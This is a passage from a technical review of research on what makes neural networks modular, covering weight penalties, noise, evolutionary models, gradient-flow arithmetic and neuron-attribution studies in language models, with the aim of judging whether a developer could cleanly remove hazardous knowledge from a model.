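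Sparse wiring can produce a high Q without separable parts. Suppose eight units form a chain, each connected only to the next. If each half of the chain is a group, each group contains 3 of the 7 connections and its degrees sum to 7, so Q is about 0.36, the same as for the two triangles joined by a bridge. But if the chain carries a signal from one end to the other, disabling either half stops the signal.

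A developer who penalises connections and sees Q rise has therefore learned mainly that the network has become sparser. A fairer comparison is with random networks that are equally sparse. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) made such a comparison by shuffling the weights of each trained network 320 times. After pruning, which deletes the weakest connections, the trained networks often divided into clusters more cleanly than all of their shuffled versions. So training does add some structure beyond sparsity. But in absolute terms the networks were "still rather monolithic", and the comparison did not test what the clusters did.

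Q can also mislead in the other direction. Mengistu and colleagues evolved networks for accuracy, low connection cost and deliberately low modularity, on a logic problem built from smaller AND and XOR problems. Q was no higher than in networks selected for accuracy alone, but the networks had more units that output the answer to one of the smaller problems. It seems that connection costs encourage networks to solve a problem in steps, and that Q detects this only some of the time. The most informative results from the retina experiment are therefore the shares of runs in which the parts matched the task (56% and 39%), rather than the rise in Q.

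### What plays the part of a connection cost in training

Computers don't impose this cost by themselves. Standard chips take as long to multiply by zero as by any other number, unless the zeros follow a pattern that the hardware can exploit, so a developer who wants connections to be costly has to add the cost to the loss. Nor can gradient descent simply count connections, because a weight of 0.001 counts as much as a weight of 1 and shrinking it slightly changes nothing. The usual substitutes penalise the size of the weights:

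L1: loss = error + λ Σ |w|

L2: loss = error + λ Σ w²

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. L1 removes connections, while L2, which is essentially the weight decay from the previous section, mostly weakens them.

To see why, take one weight w whose error is ½(w − a)², which is smallest at w = a. An L1 penalty of λ|w| pushes the weight towards zero with the same force λ however small the weight gets. If |a| is smaller than λ, this force outweighs the error's pull towards a, and the best value is exactly zero. Otherwise, for positive a, the best value is a − λ. An L2 penalty of ½λw² pushes with force λw, which fades as the weight shrinks, so the best value is a/(1 + λ), which is zero only if a is zero. The best values for λ = 0.1 are as follows.

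| Value the data would choose | Best value under L1 | Best value under L2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.045 |

In practice, gradient steps under an L1 penalty tend to move weights back and forth across zero, so developers usually finish by deleting the tiny weights that remain.

A zero weight helps separation only if it is in the right place. In the two-input model of the previous section, the L2 penalty was lower for the tangled pair of weights (½, ½) than for the modular pair (1, 0). The L1 penalty is 1 for both pairs. A penalty of log(1 + |w|) on each weight totals 0.69 for the modular pair and 0.81 for the tangled one, so it is the only one of the three that favours using a single connection. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle chose a logarithmic penalty for this reason in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025), and got better-isolated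 modules than with L1 at a given level of performance.

### Five arithmetic rules in one network

Shi and colleagues provide the most detailed test of L1 under gradient descent. They trained networks on five functions of two seven-bit binary numbers, a and b: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). Each network had three hidden layers of 300 units and 194,700 weights. The design did not assign any part of the network to a particular function. Each condition had 30 runs.

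The specialisation score from the previous section depends on how much each rule's output would change if a given weight became zero. If p₁ to p₅ are the shares of a weight's importance that belong to the five rules, its score is

(Σ pᵢ² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5)

A weight scores 0 if it matters equally to all five rules and 1 if it matters to only one. The layer's score is the average over its important weights, with more important weights counting for more.

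A weight that serves two rules equally would score 0.375. The deepest layer scored 0.28 without a penalty, which suggests that most of its important weights served several rules. Under an L1 penalty of strength 5, it scored 0.88, the same as a weight with 95% of its importance for one rule and 5% for another. Doubling the penalty did not raise the score further. The second layer became moderately specialised, and the first changed little because its weights still served many rules.

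An L2 penalty of the same strength did much less to make the network modular. The parts that Shi and colleagues extracted for each rule were larger than with L1, performed their own rule less well and were less specialised in the deeper layers. The comparison is somewhat unfair to L2, because a weight of 0.1 adds 0.1 to an L1 penalty but only 0.01 to an L2 penalty, and they did not report results for a stronger L2 penalty. But a stronger L2 penalty would still have the basic problem of leaving small weights in place.

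To check that the parts worked, they kept only the weights important to one rule and turned off the others. The network could still apply that rule but did worse on the rest. They did the same with combinations of rules. Keeping only the weights for four rules comes close to removing the fifth. They also chained the parts for addition and multiplication to compute a(a + b) without retraining.

The separation was far from complete, however. In a further experiment, Shi and colleagues gave one rule five times the usual weight in the loss. They took the share of accuracy a part kept on its own rule and subtracted the average share it kept on the other four. The difference was 0.16 to 0.19 when the favoured rule was ab or a(a + b), and much smaller when it was a² or b². (Guessing gets roughly half the bits right, so the largest possible difference is about 0.5.) They did not run a relearning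 test either. A removed rule might come back quickly, because the early layers would still hold everything it shares with the other rules.

Their theory of why L1 works also suggests when it will fail. In a simplified linear model, L1 reliably picks out the right weights only if the features a task needs are not too strongly correlated with the other features. Suppose a task needs two features that are uncorrelated with each other and affect the output in the same direction, and a third, unneeded feature has a correlation of ρ with each of them. The condition is then 2ρ < 1, so ρ must be below 0.5. The features involved in hazardous and ordinary virology occur in many of the same texts and are presumably highly correlated, so L1 would probably have trouble separating them.

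### Making long connections cost more

L1 penalizes connections without regard to their length, but in the brain, longer connections use more resources. In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) imitated this by placing the 400 hidden units of a recurrent network on a 20-by-20 grid and adding a penalty that grew with the distance between connected units. During training, they also let units swap places if that shortened the wiring. The network learned 20 simple tasks, which were modelled on experiments with rodents and monkeys and had many steps in common.

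With a distance penalty, units with similar functions ended up next to each other. With plain L1 or no penalty, they were no closer together than if their positions had been random. This is expected for L1, which ignores position, so swapping two units along with all their connections leaves the penalty unchanged. Networks trained on such tasks can form functional groups without a distance penalty, and the units in a group don't have to be neighbours to be removed, because a developer can disable units anywhere in a network.

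Soligo and colleagues tested whether a distance penalty also separates functions. They used reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards by trial and error, to train agents to move around small grids. The agents had to either avoid obstacles on the way to a goal or find the correct key. The networks that chose their moves had two hidden layers of 32 units. The penalty on a connection was log(1 + (d − 0.95)|w|), where w is the connection's weight and d is its length, which ranges from 1 for a straight connection to about 1.41 for the longest diagonal. A small weight on the longest diagonal is therefore penalized about nine times as much as the same weight on a straight connection.

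As the penalty increased, the networks split into one module for each axis of movement. The split appeared first in the later layers, and the first layer stayed shared, much as in the arithmetic networks. Disabling one module cut an agent's forward and backward moves by 83%, and the equivalent change in another network cut up and down moves by 95%. In the obstacle tasks, an agent with a disabled module succeeded less often overall, but its remaining moves were no more likely to end in failure. This is fairly close to clean removal, but again there was no relearning test.

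At the penalty strength where modules appeared, the success rate was 11.4% lower in the flat obstacle task, 12.5% lower in its three-dimensional version and 0.8% lower in the key task. With stronger penalties, the agents increasingly ignored obstacles and eventually considered only the goal. Beyond a certain strength, performance collapsed and the networks stopped being sparse. The penalty first removed what contributed least to reward, which is a risk for anyone who tries this on a language model, because it might first remove knowledge that is rarely useful but that people still want.

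### Noise that grows with activity

The noise in real neurons tends to grow with their firing rate. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, added noise of this kind to small networks with three hidden layers of 32 units. The networks had four inputs and four outputs, and each output depended on only one input. The variance of a unit's noise was proportional to |h|^α, where h is the unit's activity. The networks divided into four modules when α was 1 (Poisson noise) or 2, but did not separate when α was 0, which makes the noise the same at every level of activity.

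Their analysis connects noise to penalties. For a network with one hidden layer, noise of strength σ adds on average

σ² Σ w²|h|^α

to the loss, where the sum runs over the weights leaving the hidden units and h is the activity of the unit each weight leaves. When α = 0, the activity drops out and only an L2 penalty remains. L2 doesn't discourage mixing here. Two units that carry one signal each might have the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two that carry a mixture of both might have (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The squares sum to 2 in both cases. When α is larger, a strong signal creates noise in every unit that carries it, and an output connected to those units picks up noise from signals it doesn't need. Keeping the signals apart avoids this, at least in nonlinear networks. In the linear networks they tested, with ordinary inputs, the effect disappeared.

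Dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training, is noise of this kind with α = 2. Qian and colleagues found that it produced modules too. Lange and colleagues had already found that dropout greatly increased modularity, while penalties on the weights had smaller effects.

Qian and colleagues are less positive about L1 than Shi and colleagues are. In their simplest linear networks, L1 made the connections sparse without grouping the units into modules, and in deeper ones it left so few connections that their measure of modularity became unstable. But Qian and colleagues looked for groups of units with the same inputs, whereas Shi and colleagues asked what each weight was for, which is closer to what a developer needs to know.

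Even the right kind of noise may not be practical for many separate functions. More noise made the networks more modular but less accurate. Qian and colleagues avoided much of that loss by replacing the noise with an equivalent penalty, but the amount of data required was still a problem. They estimate that discovering D independent subtasks takes a number of examples proportional to D × m^D, where m is the number needed for one. If m is 3, four subtasks take on the order of 300 examples and ten take about 600,000. This formula may not apply to language models, because text is not made of independent numerical functions. It does show that success with four subtasks is weak evidence that the method would work with thousands.

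### Rewarding clusters directly

All of these methods hope that modules will appear as a by-product. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, instead put modularity itself into the loss. They divided the units on either side of a layer of weights into clusters and defined clusterability as

C = (sum of w² within clusters) / (sum of all w²)

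With two clusters, random weights give a C of about 0.5, and an ordinary image network reached only 0.6. They then trained networks for high C as well as low error, using four clusters whose members they chose arbitrarily.

This changed the wiring very effectively. A small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) learned modular addition perfectly with every component completely divided into clusters. But the clusters were no more specialised in tasks than arbitrary groups of units in ordinary networks.

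In the image experiments, one cluster of a clustered network trained to recognise ten kinds of object was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks. Networks trained without the clusterability loss also had parts that specialised in particular objects, so the truck cluster alone does not show that the loss produces removable modules. Gemma, a language model with a billion parameters, was fine-tuned on chemistry questions. Hardly any of its clusters specialised in a category of question, with or without the loss, and the clustered model performed worse. GPT-2, an older and smaller language model, was a partial exception, because with the loss fewer of its clusters could get the same example right on their own. However, for 80% of the examples no single cluster was enough.

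The method did have the benefit of making circuits smaller. The smallest set of connections that could recognise a given kind of object had 61% more parameters on average in an ordinary image network than in the clustered one. Smaller circuits should make a network easier to study, but they aren't necessarily separate from each other.

The lack of specialisation has two likely causes. Golechha and colleagues clustered only some of the weights (in the language models, the ones entering and leaving certain layers), so information could still mix elsewhere. The loss also specified where the boundaries should be but not what should go on each side, so a network can satisfy it by spreading every task across all four clusters.

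### Which of these pressures language models face

Published recipes for training large language models usually include L2 weight decay, but rarely L1, a distance penalty or a clusterability loss. Early models such as GPT-2 used dropout, but many later recipes leave it out because a model trained on most of its text only once has little opportunity to memorise it. L2 is therefore the only one of these pressures that standard training reliably includes, and it did the least to separate functions in these experiments.

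| Pressure | Source | Largest network tested | Did the parts specialise? | In standard pretraining? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection cost in evolution | Clune and colleagues | 129 weights and thresholds | In about half of runs | No |
| L1 | Shi and colleagues | 194,700 weights | Yes, in later layers | Rarely |
| L2 | Shi and colleagues | 194,700 weights | Much less than under L1 | Yes |
| Distance penalty, recurrent network | Liu and colleagues | 400 hidden units | Yes, in neighbouring units | No |
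| Distance penalty, reinforcement learning | Soligo and colleagues | Two layers of 32 units | Yes | No |
| Activity-dependent noise | Qian and colleagues | Three layers of 32 units | Yes | Sometimes, as dropout |
| Clusterability loss | Golechha and colleagues | A billion parameters | No more than usual | No |

The encouraging results all come from tiny networks. A language model with 100 billion parameters is about 500,000 times as large as the arithmetic networks. Shi and colleagues also found selective parts in a very small transformer, but they compared penalties only in the simpler networks. The only method tried on a billion-parameter model failed to produce specialised parts. That test used fine-tuning, so nobody in these studies has pretrained a large model under a connection cost.

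A developer could try an L1 penalty in pretraining, and the arithmetic results are good enough to justify the experiment on a small language model. But even if the method scales, there is reason to expect it to work poorly on dual-use knowledge, because a penalty on connections discourages duplication. If vaccine research and weapon-making both depend on the same knowledge of proteins, one shared copy needs half as many connections as two separate ones, and so incurs a smaller penalty. The agents that had to find a key behaved this way. Both of their movement modules needed information about which key was the right one, and they shared that input at every penalty strength Soligo and colleagues tried.

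## The view that evolvability and the rules of change make networks modular

Many biologists think faster adaptation explains much of the modularity in living things. Adapting faster is an advantage only when something needs to change, though, whereas needing less wiring is an advantage in every generation. Wagner and Altenberg (1996) set out the argument for evolvability in *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability*, starting from a puzzle in computing. In 1959, Friedberg tried to evolve working programs by altering their code at random and keeping the better versions, but he failed because the alterations scrambled whatever the programs did. Koza later succeeded by recombining whole branches of a program's structure. Mutation and selection therefore work only if the system is built so that random changes sometimes improve it, a property Wagner and Altenberg call evolvability.

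On this view, evolvability mainly requires that improving one part doesn't undo progress in the others. Suppose a mutation affects ten functions and is equally likely to help or harm each of them, independently of the rest. Only about one in a thousand of these mutations helps all ten functions, whereas half of those that affect a single function help it. (This overstates the difference, because a mutation can do more good than harm without helping every function.) Lineages with modular genomes should therefore improve faster and eventually replace the others.

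### Why this selection may be too weak

Selection acts on what a network does, while modularity describes how the network is arranged. Espinosa-Soto (2018) points out in *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* that modularity therefore doesn't raise fitness by itself and has to spread along with something that does. A gene variant that makes the network more modular might raise the chance of a helpful mutation elsewhere in the genome, and the two could spread together. But Wagner and Altenberg note that this works only without recombination, because the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction soon separates the variant from the mutation it made more likely.

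They also consider selection that pushes one trait in a new direction while holding the others constant, which favours any variant that disconnects that trait from the rest. This can work with recombination, but slowly. In their simulated population of 200, the variability of the trait shifted gradually over about 4,000 generations, while the trait moved 14 standard deviations.

Modularity doesn't always speed up adaptation. *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (Lorenz, Jeng and Deem, 2012) describes a model by Welch and Waxman in which modularity helped when a single trait was far from its best value, but could slow adaptation when every trait was equally far off.

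The best evidence that selection can produce evolvability comes from an experiment on bacteria. Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025), in *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, kept four sets of eight lineages and required each lineage to switch repeatedly, by mutation, between producing a lot of cellulose and producing none. When a lineage failed to switch in time, a surviving one took its place. In one set, a lineage evolved a repeated stretch of DNA in a regulatory gene. Gaining or losing a repeat switched the gene off or on, and such mutations became about 10,000 times as frequent as in the ancestor. Two other sets evolved much higher mutation rates across the genome.

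This answers the objection that selection can't prepare for the future, at least when the future keeps resembling the past. But the experimenters set up the competition between lineages, and the result was a gene that mutates easily, not a modular network. In simulations by Kashtan and colleagues, summarised by Lorenz and colleagues, networks that evolved across varied environments became modular if populations sometimes went extinct and left niches to fill. Without extinctions, the networks became highly fit but stayed non-modular. Kim, Ardell and Kryazhimskiy (2026), in *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms*, describe selection for evolvability as the emerging consensus, but say the theory is still incomplete.

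Gene duplication is another possible source of modules. Copying part of a network immediately makes the network more modular, and Wagner and Altenberg suggest that genomes tend to keep the new genes that disturb existing functions least. Lorenz and colleagues are more doubtful. In one model they review, modules that duplication helped create were hard to maintain because networks drifted back to equally fit, non-modular forms. Most of the proteins that regulate genes in the bacterium *E. coli* also seem to have come from other organisms rather than from duplication. Ordinary gradient descent has no step that copies units. Even if a developer copied a unit and all its connections exactly, the two copies would receive identical gradients and stay identical until something such as dropout made them differ.

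### What could take the place of lineages

A single training run has no competing lineages, but developers keep some architectures and abandon others. They might favour networks that are easy to adapt, since a model that fine-tunes well is more useful. This selection is probably weak, because it has far fewer candidates and generations than the evolutionary simulations and acts on many other traits, including accuracy and running costs. Developers also usually reuse the architecture and training recipe rather than the learned wiring.

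Developers could instead design networks to be modular. Salatiello argues that they should build modules for particular problems, because the No Free Lunch theorem implies that no learning method is best for every possible problem. The conclusion is reasonable, but the theorem gives it little support. Problems involving human text are a tiny and highly structured subset of all possible problems, and one general-purpose network might handle them very well.

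Meta-learning comes closer to selection for evolvability. It trains a network to learn new tasks quickly, for example by minimising the loss after an update instead of before it:

meta-loss = L(θ − η × gradient of L at θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, and the average is over many tasks. This objective rewards fast adaptation directly, which ordinary pretraining doesn't, but it doesn't specify how the network should become fast. The AI Safety Camp team's explanation for its failed replication applies here too, since a tangled network can be only a few changes away from another tangled network that does the next task.

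An ordinary training run could favor broad minima. A minimum is a setting of the weights from which no small change lowers the loss, and it is broad if small changes hardly raise the loss. The weights keep jittering because each batch of examples is different, which should knock a network out of a narrow minimum more easily than out of a broad one.

In 2022, the AI Safety Camp team conjectured that modular solutions tend to have broader minima. A module exchanges little information with the rest of the network, so there should be many ways to change its insides without changing its output. One objection is that a tangled network is a single large module, and its insides can also change in many ways. The team reported that early experiments with simple networks on the retina task seemed to support the conjecture, and asked for replications with other tasks and network sizes. This evidence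 is thin, especially since experiments with changing goals on the same task had already given conflicting results.

The team's further analysis, *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features* (2022), makes the link between breadth and modularity less direct. To a second-order approximation, the breadth of a minimum depends on how many independent features the network computes from its input and how large they are. A modular solution is therefore broader only if it uses fewer or smaller features. In the two-weight example used earlier, where any pair with a₁ + a₂ = 1 meets the goal, the error is (a₁ + a₂ − 1)². Its curvature is the same at the modular solution (1, 0) as at the tangled one (½, ½), so a preference for breadth favors neither.

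### Adding to a connection or multiplying it

The way mutations change connections might produce modules even without selection for evolvability. *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* (Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues, 2013) compared two kinds of mutation. A sum-rule mutation adds a random number to a connection's strength, and a product-rule mutation multiplies the strength by a random number. Most simulations of evolution use the sum rule, but the product rule is more realistic because mutations change the energy with which molecules bind by roughly additive amounts, and the strength of an interaction depends exponentially on that energy.

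The two rules treat weak connections differently. Suppose each sum-rule mutation adds or subtracts 0.1 with equal probability, and each product-rule mutation multiplies or divides by 1.1 with equal probability. The last column gives the range within one standard deviation, measured on a logarithmic scale for the product rule.

| Rule | Starting strength | After one mutation | Typical range after 100 mutations |
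|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 0.9 or 1.1 | 0 to 2 |
| Sum | 0.01 | −0.09 or 0.11 | −0.99 to 1.01 |
| Product | 1 | 0.91 or 1.1 | 0.39 to 2.6 |
| Product | 0.01 | 0.009 or 0.011 | 0.004 to 0.026 |

Under the sum rule, a weak connection becomes strong almost as easily as a strong one becomes weak. Under the product rule, a weak connection tends to stay weak, and a connection of zero never changes. Many product rules also reduce strengths more often than they increase them. For instance, multiplying by 0.5 may be as likely as multiplying by 1.5, but reversing a halving requires multiplying by 2. Friedlander and colleagues found that this asymmetry helps but isn't necessary.

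In the simplest test, two numbers had to add up to 1. Populations reached the line of perfect solutions under both rules. They spread out along it under the sum rule, but under the product rule they gathered near its ends, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), because mutations moved them along the line more slowly when one number was close to zero.

The main test used two matrices, A and B, whose product had to equal a goal matrix G. This is equivalent to a linear network with one hidden layer, where B connects the inputs to the hidden units and A connects the hidden units to the outputs. When G was a full-rank 3-by-3 matrix with no zeros, the product rule produced six zeros among the 18 elements of A and B, the most that any perfect solution can have. The sum rule produced no zeros. Elements never reach exactly zero, so those below 0.1% of the average were counted as zeros.

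These sparse networks weren't necessarily modular, because the goal had no separate parts. Friedlander and colleagues then used modular goals, in which each input or group of inputs affects only its own outputs. The simplest is the identity matrix, which passes each input to its own output. A modular network can do this, but so can any invertible matrix paired with its inverse, and nearly all such pairs are non-modular. Both rules reached high fitness, but only the product rule produced modular networks. When the goal had larger blocks, the product rule produced modules that matched them, and when the goal was nearly modular, so were the networks.

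This did not require changing goals or a penalty on connections, and it worked for a wide range of mutation sizes. It failed when selection was too strict for the population to explore. The sum rule could also produce sparse networks if connection strengths could not be negative, but that restriction is unrealistic for genes that can suppress as well as activate one another.

The need for a modular goal is a more serious limit. Espinosa-Soto likewise found in simulated gene networks that sparseness was neither necessary nor sufficient for modularity, though it strengthened the effect of other causes, such as selection for additional patterns of gene activity. The product rule may sharpen divisions that the task already has, but there is little reason to expect it to separate hazardous from ordinary virology if the task mixes them.

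### Which rule gradient descent resembles

Gradient descent resembles the sum rule for an individual weight, because a weight of 0.001 moves as far as a weight of 1 if their gradients are equal. But a signal usually passes through several weights in succession, and the strength of the whole path is the product of those weights.

Consider a path of strength w = uv, where u is the weight into a hidden unit and v is the weight out of it. The calculation is simplest for gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. By the chain rule,

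du/dt = −v × dL/dw

dv/dt = −u × dL/dw

Since dw/dt = v × du/dt + u × dv/dt, it follows that

dw/dt = −(u² + v²) × dL/dw

If u and v are equal in size, u² + v² is 2|w|, and so

dw/dt = −2|w| × dL/dw

The path therefore changes at a rate proportional to its own strength, as under the product rule. Factors that start equal in size stay equal, because u² − v² doesn't change during gradient flow. Finite steps preserve the pattern, since if u = v, one step multiplies w by (1 − ηg)², where g is dL/dw.

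This makes strong paths outgrow weak ones. Suppose two paths both start at 0.01 and the data pull on the first twice as hard as on the second. When the first reaches 1, the second has reached only 0.1. Two ordinary weights with the same starting values and the same pulls would reach 1 and about 0.5.

However, gradient flow lacks the random wandering that carried Friedlander and colleagues' populations to the ends of the line. If two paths have to add up to 1 and start at 0.02 and 0.04, the pull on both is always the same, so their ratio never changes and they stop at ⅓ and ⅔. Noise from random batches might supply some wandering, but the equations above don't include that noise.

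Adam, an optimiser widely used for language models, weakens the resemblance to the product rule. It divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, so weights with small gradients change about as much per step as the others. With a steady gradient, u and v each change by about η per step, and w changes by about η(|u| + |v|). The table compares how fast a path changes with how fast a single ordinary weight changes under the same method.

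| u | v | w | Relative speed, gradient flow | Relative speed, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A weak path is 100 times slower than a strong one under gradient flow but only 10 times slower under Adam, so it escapes more easily under Adam. The third and fourth rows show that a path is slow only if both of its factors are small.

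Weight decay has the opposite effect. It shrinks every weight by a constant proportion, which is a product-rule change, and it reduces any difference between u² and v². When the factors are equal in size, a penalty of ½λ(u² + v²) equals λ|w|, an L1 penalty on the path. A path then survives only if the gradient from the data supports it with a strength greater than λ. When weight decay is combined with Adam in the usual way, Adam's normalisation enlarges small gradients but does not change the decay, so a small but steady gradient can preserve a path that an L1 penalty would remove.

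All this assumes that each path has its own hidden unit. In a real layer, many paths share each unit, and the result can be quite different. In Friedlander and colleagues' matrix problem, let R be any rotation of the hidden layer. Replacing A with AR and B with RᵀB, where Rᵀ reverses the rotation, leaves AB unchanged, and gradient descent from the rotated start follows the original route, rotated by R. If the starting weights come from the same bell curve, every rotation of a start is equally likely, so training is no more likely to reach a modular solution than any of its tangled rotations. L2 weight decay preserves this symmetry. In this model, then, gradient descent should produce tangled networks, as the sum rule does. L1, Adam and nonlinear units break the symmetry but don't guarantee modules.

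These conclusions were derived for simple linear networks, not measured on trained language models. The closest evidence from training is Sandbrink and colleagues' gated network, in which each path multiplies a set of weights by a gate. It formed modules only with alternating tasks, fast gates and special penalties, so multiplication alone was not enough.

### Learning quickly and relearning quickly

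A modular network might also be better at learning during its lifetime, which would give selection a more immediate benefit to act on. Ellefsen and colleagues tested this with simulated animals that had to learn which foods were poisonous. Each animal lived for three years, and each year had a summer and a winter with different foods. The poisonous foods stayed the same throughout an animal's life but varied between lives, so animals couldn't evolve to know them from birth. Animals that remembered through the winter which summer foods were poisonous had an advantage.

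The networks evolved for 20,000 generations, with selection either for performance alone or for both performance and few connections. They could also evolve neuromodulation, which lets some neurons turn learning up or down in particular connections. A score of 0.5 corresponds to eating everything or nothing, and 1 is perfect.

| Condition | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
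| Normal | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Learned weights randomised between seasons | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| No neuromodulation | 0.70 | 0.72 |

The connection cost helped a great deal in the normal condition but gave no advantage when the experimenters erased everything between seasons, which suggests that its main benefit was to stop new learning from overwriting old learning. Performance was poor without neuromodulation, so a network needs some way to switch learning off in the parts it isn't using. Ordinary gradient descent has no built-in way to do this, although a path with two small factors is partly protected.

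It is less certain that modularity was responsible. The networks with a cost had a median of 35.5 connections, compared with 82 for the others, and Ellefsen and colleagues acknowledge that sparseness itself might reduce forgetting. Their higher Q doesn't rule this out, because Q rises in sparse networks anyway. There is better evidence for modularity in where the networks put the reward and punishment signals. 31% of the networks with a cost put them in a separate module, compared with 4% of the others, and networks with this separation performed better. But summer and winter foods had separate inputs, which made the two skills unusually easy to keep apart. Ellefsen and colleagues leave open whether the benefit would remain if the skills shared inputs, as hazardous and ordinary biology do.

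A network that adapts quickly may also regain a capability that a developer has removed. Barnett and colleagues' bacteria became good at returning to a state they had lost, because their history had left them one easy mutation away from it. Clune and colleagues' modular networks likewise switched between goals in a few generations, in either direction.

The path w = uv shows how this could happen in a trained network. Setting u to zero removes the path's effect, but if v is still 1, retraining changes w as fast as it would change an ordinary weight. If both are zero, their gradients are zero too, and gradient descent can't revive the path. A developer who deletes a module should therefore zero the weights into and out of it as well as those inside it. This only prevents accidental revival through that path. Anyone who has the weights can replace the zeros with small random numbers and retrain,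 and the rest of the network may learn to do the module's job.

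## The view that varied tasks are enough

The language models that Han and colleagues studied developed groups of neurons for different kinds of task as they learned to predict very varied text and then to follow instructions. Their training had no alternating goals, no penalty on long connections and no competing lineages. If varied text is enough to produce such groups, large models may already contain the divisions a developer needs, and the remaining work is to find them.

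### How attribution patching finds a task's neurons

The study uses attribution patching, a fast way to estimate how much each neuron contributes to a model's answer. It starts from pairs of prompts that differ in one detail that changes the right answer. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". Measuring a neuron's contribution directly would mean running the model on one prompt, giving that neuron the activity it had on the other prompt, and seeing how far the answer shifts. These models have between 1.3 and 2.5 million neurons, so testing them all this way would take millions of runs for every pair.

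Attribution patching replaces those runs with an estimate. The experimenters run the model on both prompts and record the activity z of every neuron at the last token. They also take the model's score for the right continuation minus its score for the wrong one, and calculate the gradient of this difference, which is the rate at which it would change if a neuron's activity rose slightly. Then, for each neuron,

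attribution = (z on the original − z on the alternative) × gradient

Suppose a neuron's activity is 2 after "keys" and 0.5 after "key", and its gradient is 0.4. Its attribution is the difference in activity times the gradient, 1.5 × 0.4, or 0.6. Another neuron might respond to the plural just as strongly but have a gradient of zero, because nothing later in the network uses its signal for the verb, so its attribution is zero. A neuron that strongly affects the verb but has the same activity on both prompts also has an attribution of zero. The method assumes that a neuron's effect changes linearly with its activity, which is only roughly true, so Han and colleagues checked the results by disabling neurons.

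For each task, they added up each neuron's scores over all the pairs and kept the top 0.1% of neurons. To compare two tasks, they divided the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either. This overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. For sets of equal size, that means two tasks in the same domain shared about 23% of their neurons, and two tasks in different domains about 6%.

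When Han and colleagues used an algorithm to group the tasks by neuron overlap alone, the groups matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Tasks in the same domain also tend to use the same words, which could produce some of this overlap, but grouping the tasks by the similarity of their wording scored 0.39 at best.

### How clean the separation is

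Disabling a task's neurons lowers accuracy by an average of 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5 points on tasks in other domains, but the damage varies widely between domains. The last two columns below give the same two measures, in percentage points.

| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Damage within domain | Damage to other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
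| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Language separates most cleanly. The separation is weaker for physical reasoning, and for social reasoning the difference in damage was not statistically significant.

The separation is also limited to the neurons that matter most. Among the top 0.05% of neurons, overlap was 5.4 times as high within domains as across them, but among the top 5% it was only 1.4 times as high. In one model with 32 billion parameters, disabling the top 5% of neurons for a domain lowered scores by 43 points in that domain and by almost 17 points in other domains.

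How the neurons are disabled matters even more to a developer. In the main experiment, each selected neuron received the activity it would have had on the alternative prompt, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Deleting a neuron sets its activity to zero, which only removes information. When Han and colleagues deleted neurons in the same 32-billion-parameter model, the damage within formal reasoning fell from 32.9 points to 6.2, and within physical reasoning from 14.9 to 3.7. The damage stayed concentrated in the right domain, but most of the ability survived. A developer could remove more of the ability by deleting more neurons, but would then delete some that other domains use.

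Han and colleagues also ran the analysis on the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. It did nearly as well as the large models on language but failed the reasoning tasks, usually because it ranked the same answer higher for both prompts in a pair. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. Han and colleagues conclude that modularity depends on being able to do the tasks. That is plausible, but GPT-2 is also about 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models, so the comparison can't show whether ability or size explains the result. Attribution patching can also detect little in a model whose answer doesn't change with the detail that should determine it.

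### Interference instead of energy

Neuroscientists have often explained specialisation in the brain by the need to save energy. The brain uses roughly 20% of the body's energy, and keeping only a few neurons active for each task reduces that amount. Han and colleagues point out that nothing in a language model's loss penalises active neurons. The need to save energy therefore can't be necessary for functional modularity, whatever its role in the brain.

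They suggest that the cause is interference, which can happen in two ways. One is during processing. Predicting the end of a detective novel may require deduction, a grasp of people's motives and some physics all at once, and signals that share the same neurons could corrupt one another. The other is during learning, when an update for one task can spoil another. If g_A and g_B are the gradients of the losses on tasks A and B, a small training step on A changes the loss on B by approximately

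−η × (g_A · g_B)

where η is the learning rate and the dot product g_A · g_B multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If the product is negative, learning A makes B worse. If the two tasks use different weights, the product is zero and neither disturbs the other.

This explanation is reasonable, and it resembles Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's account of genes that have to do several jobs. But Han and colleagues did not test it, which they could have done by varying how much the tasks conflict during training. If the product in the formula is positive, learning A improves B, and keeping the tasks in separate weights would lose that benefit. Interference should therefore separate only tasks that conflict.

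### When two quantities get separate units

For much simpler networks, there is an exact condition for separation. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, analysed a linear network that has to encode several variables in its units and then recover them exactly. Activity can't go below zero, and the network minimises

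average of Σ z² + λ Σ w²

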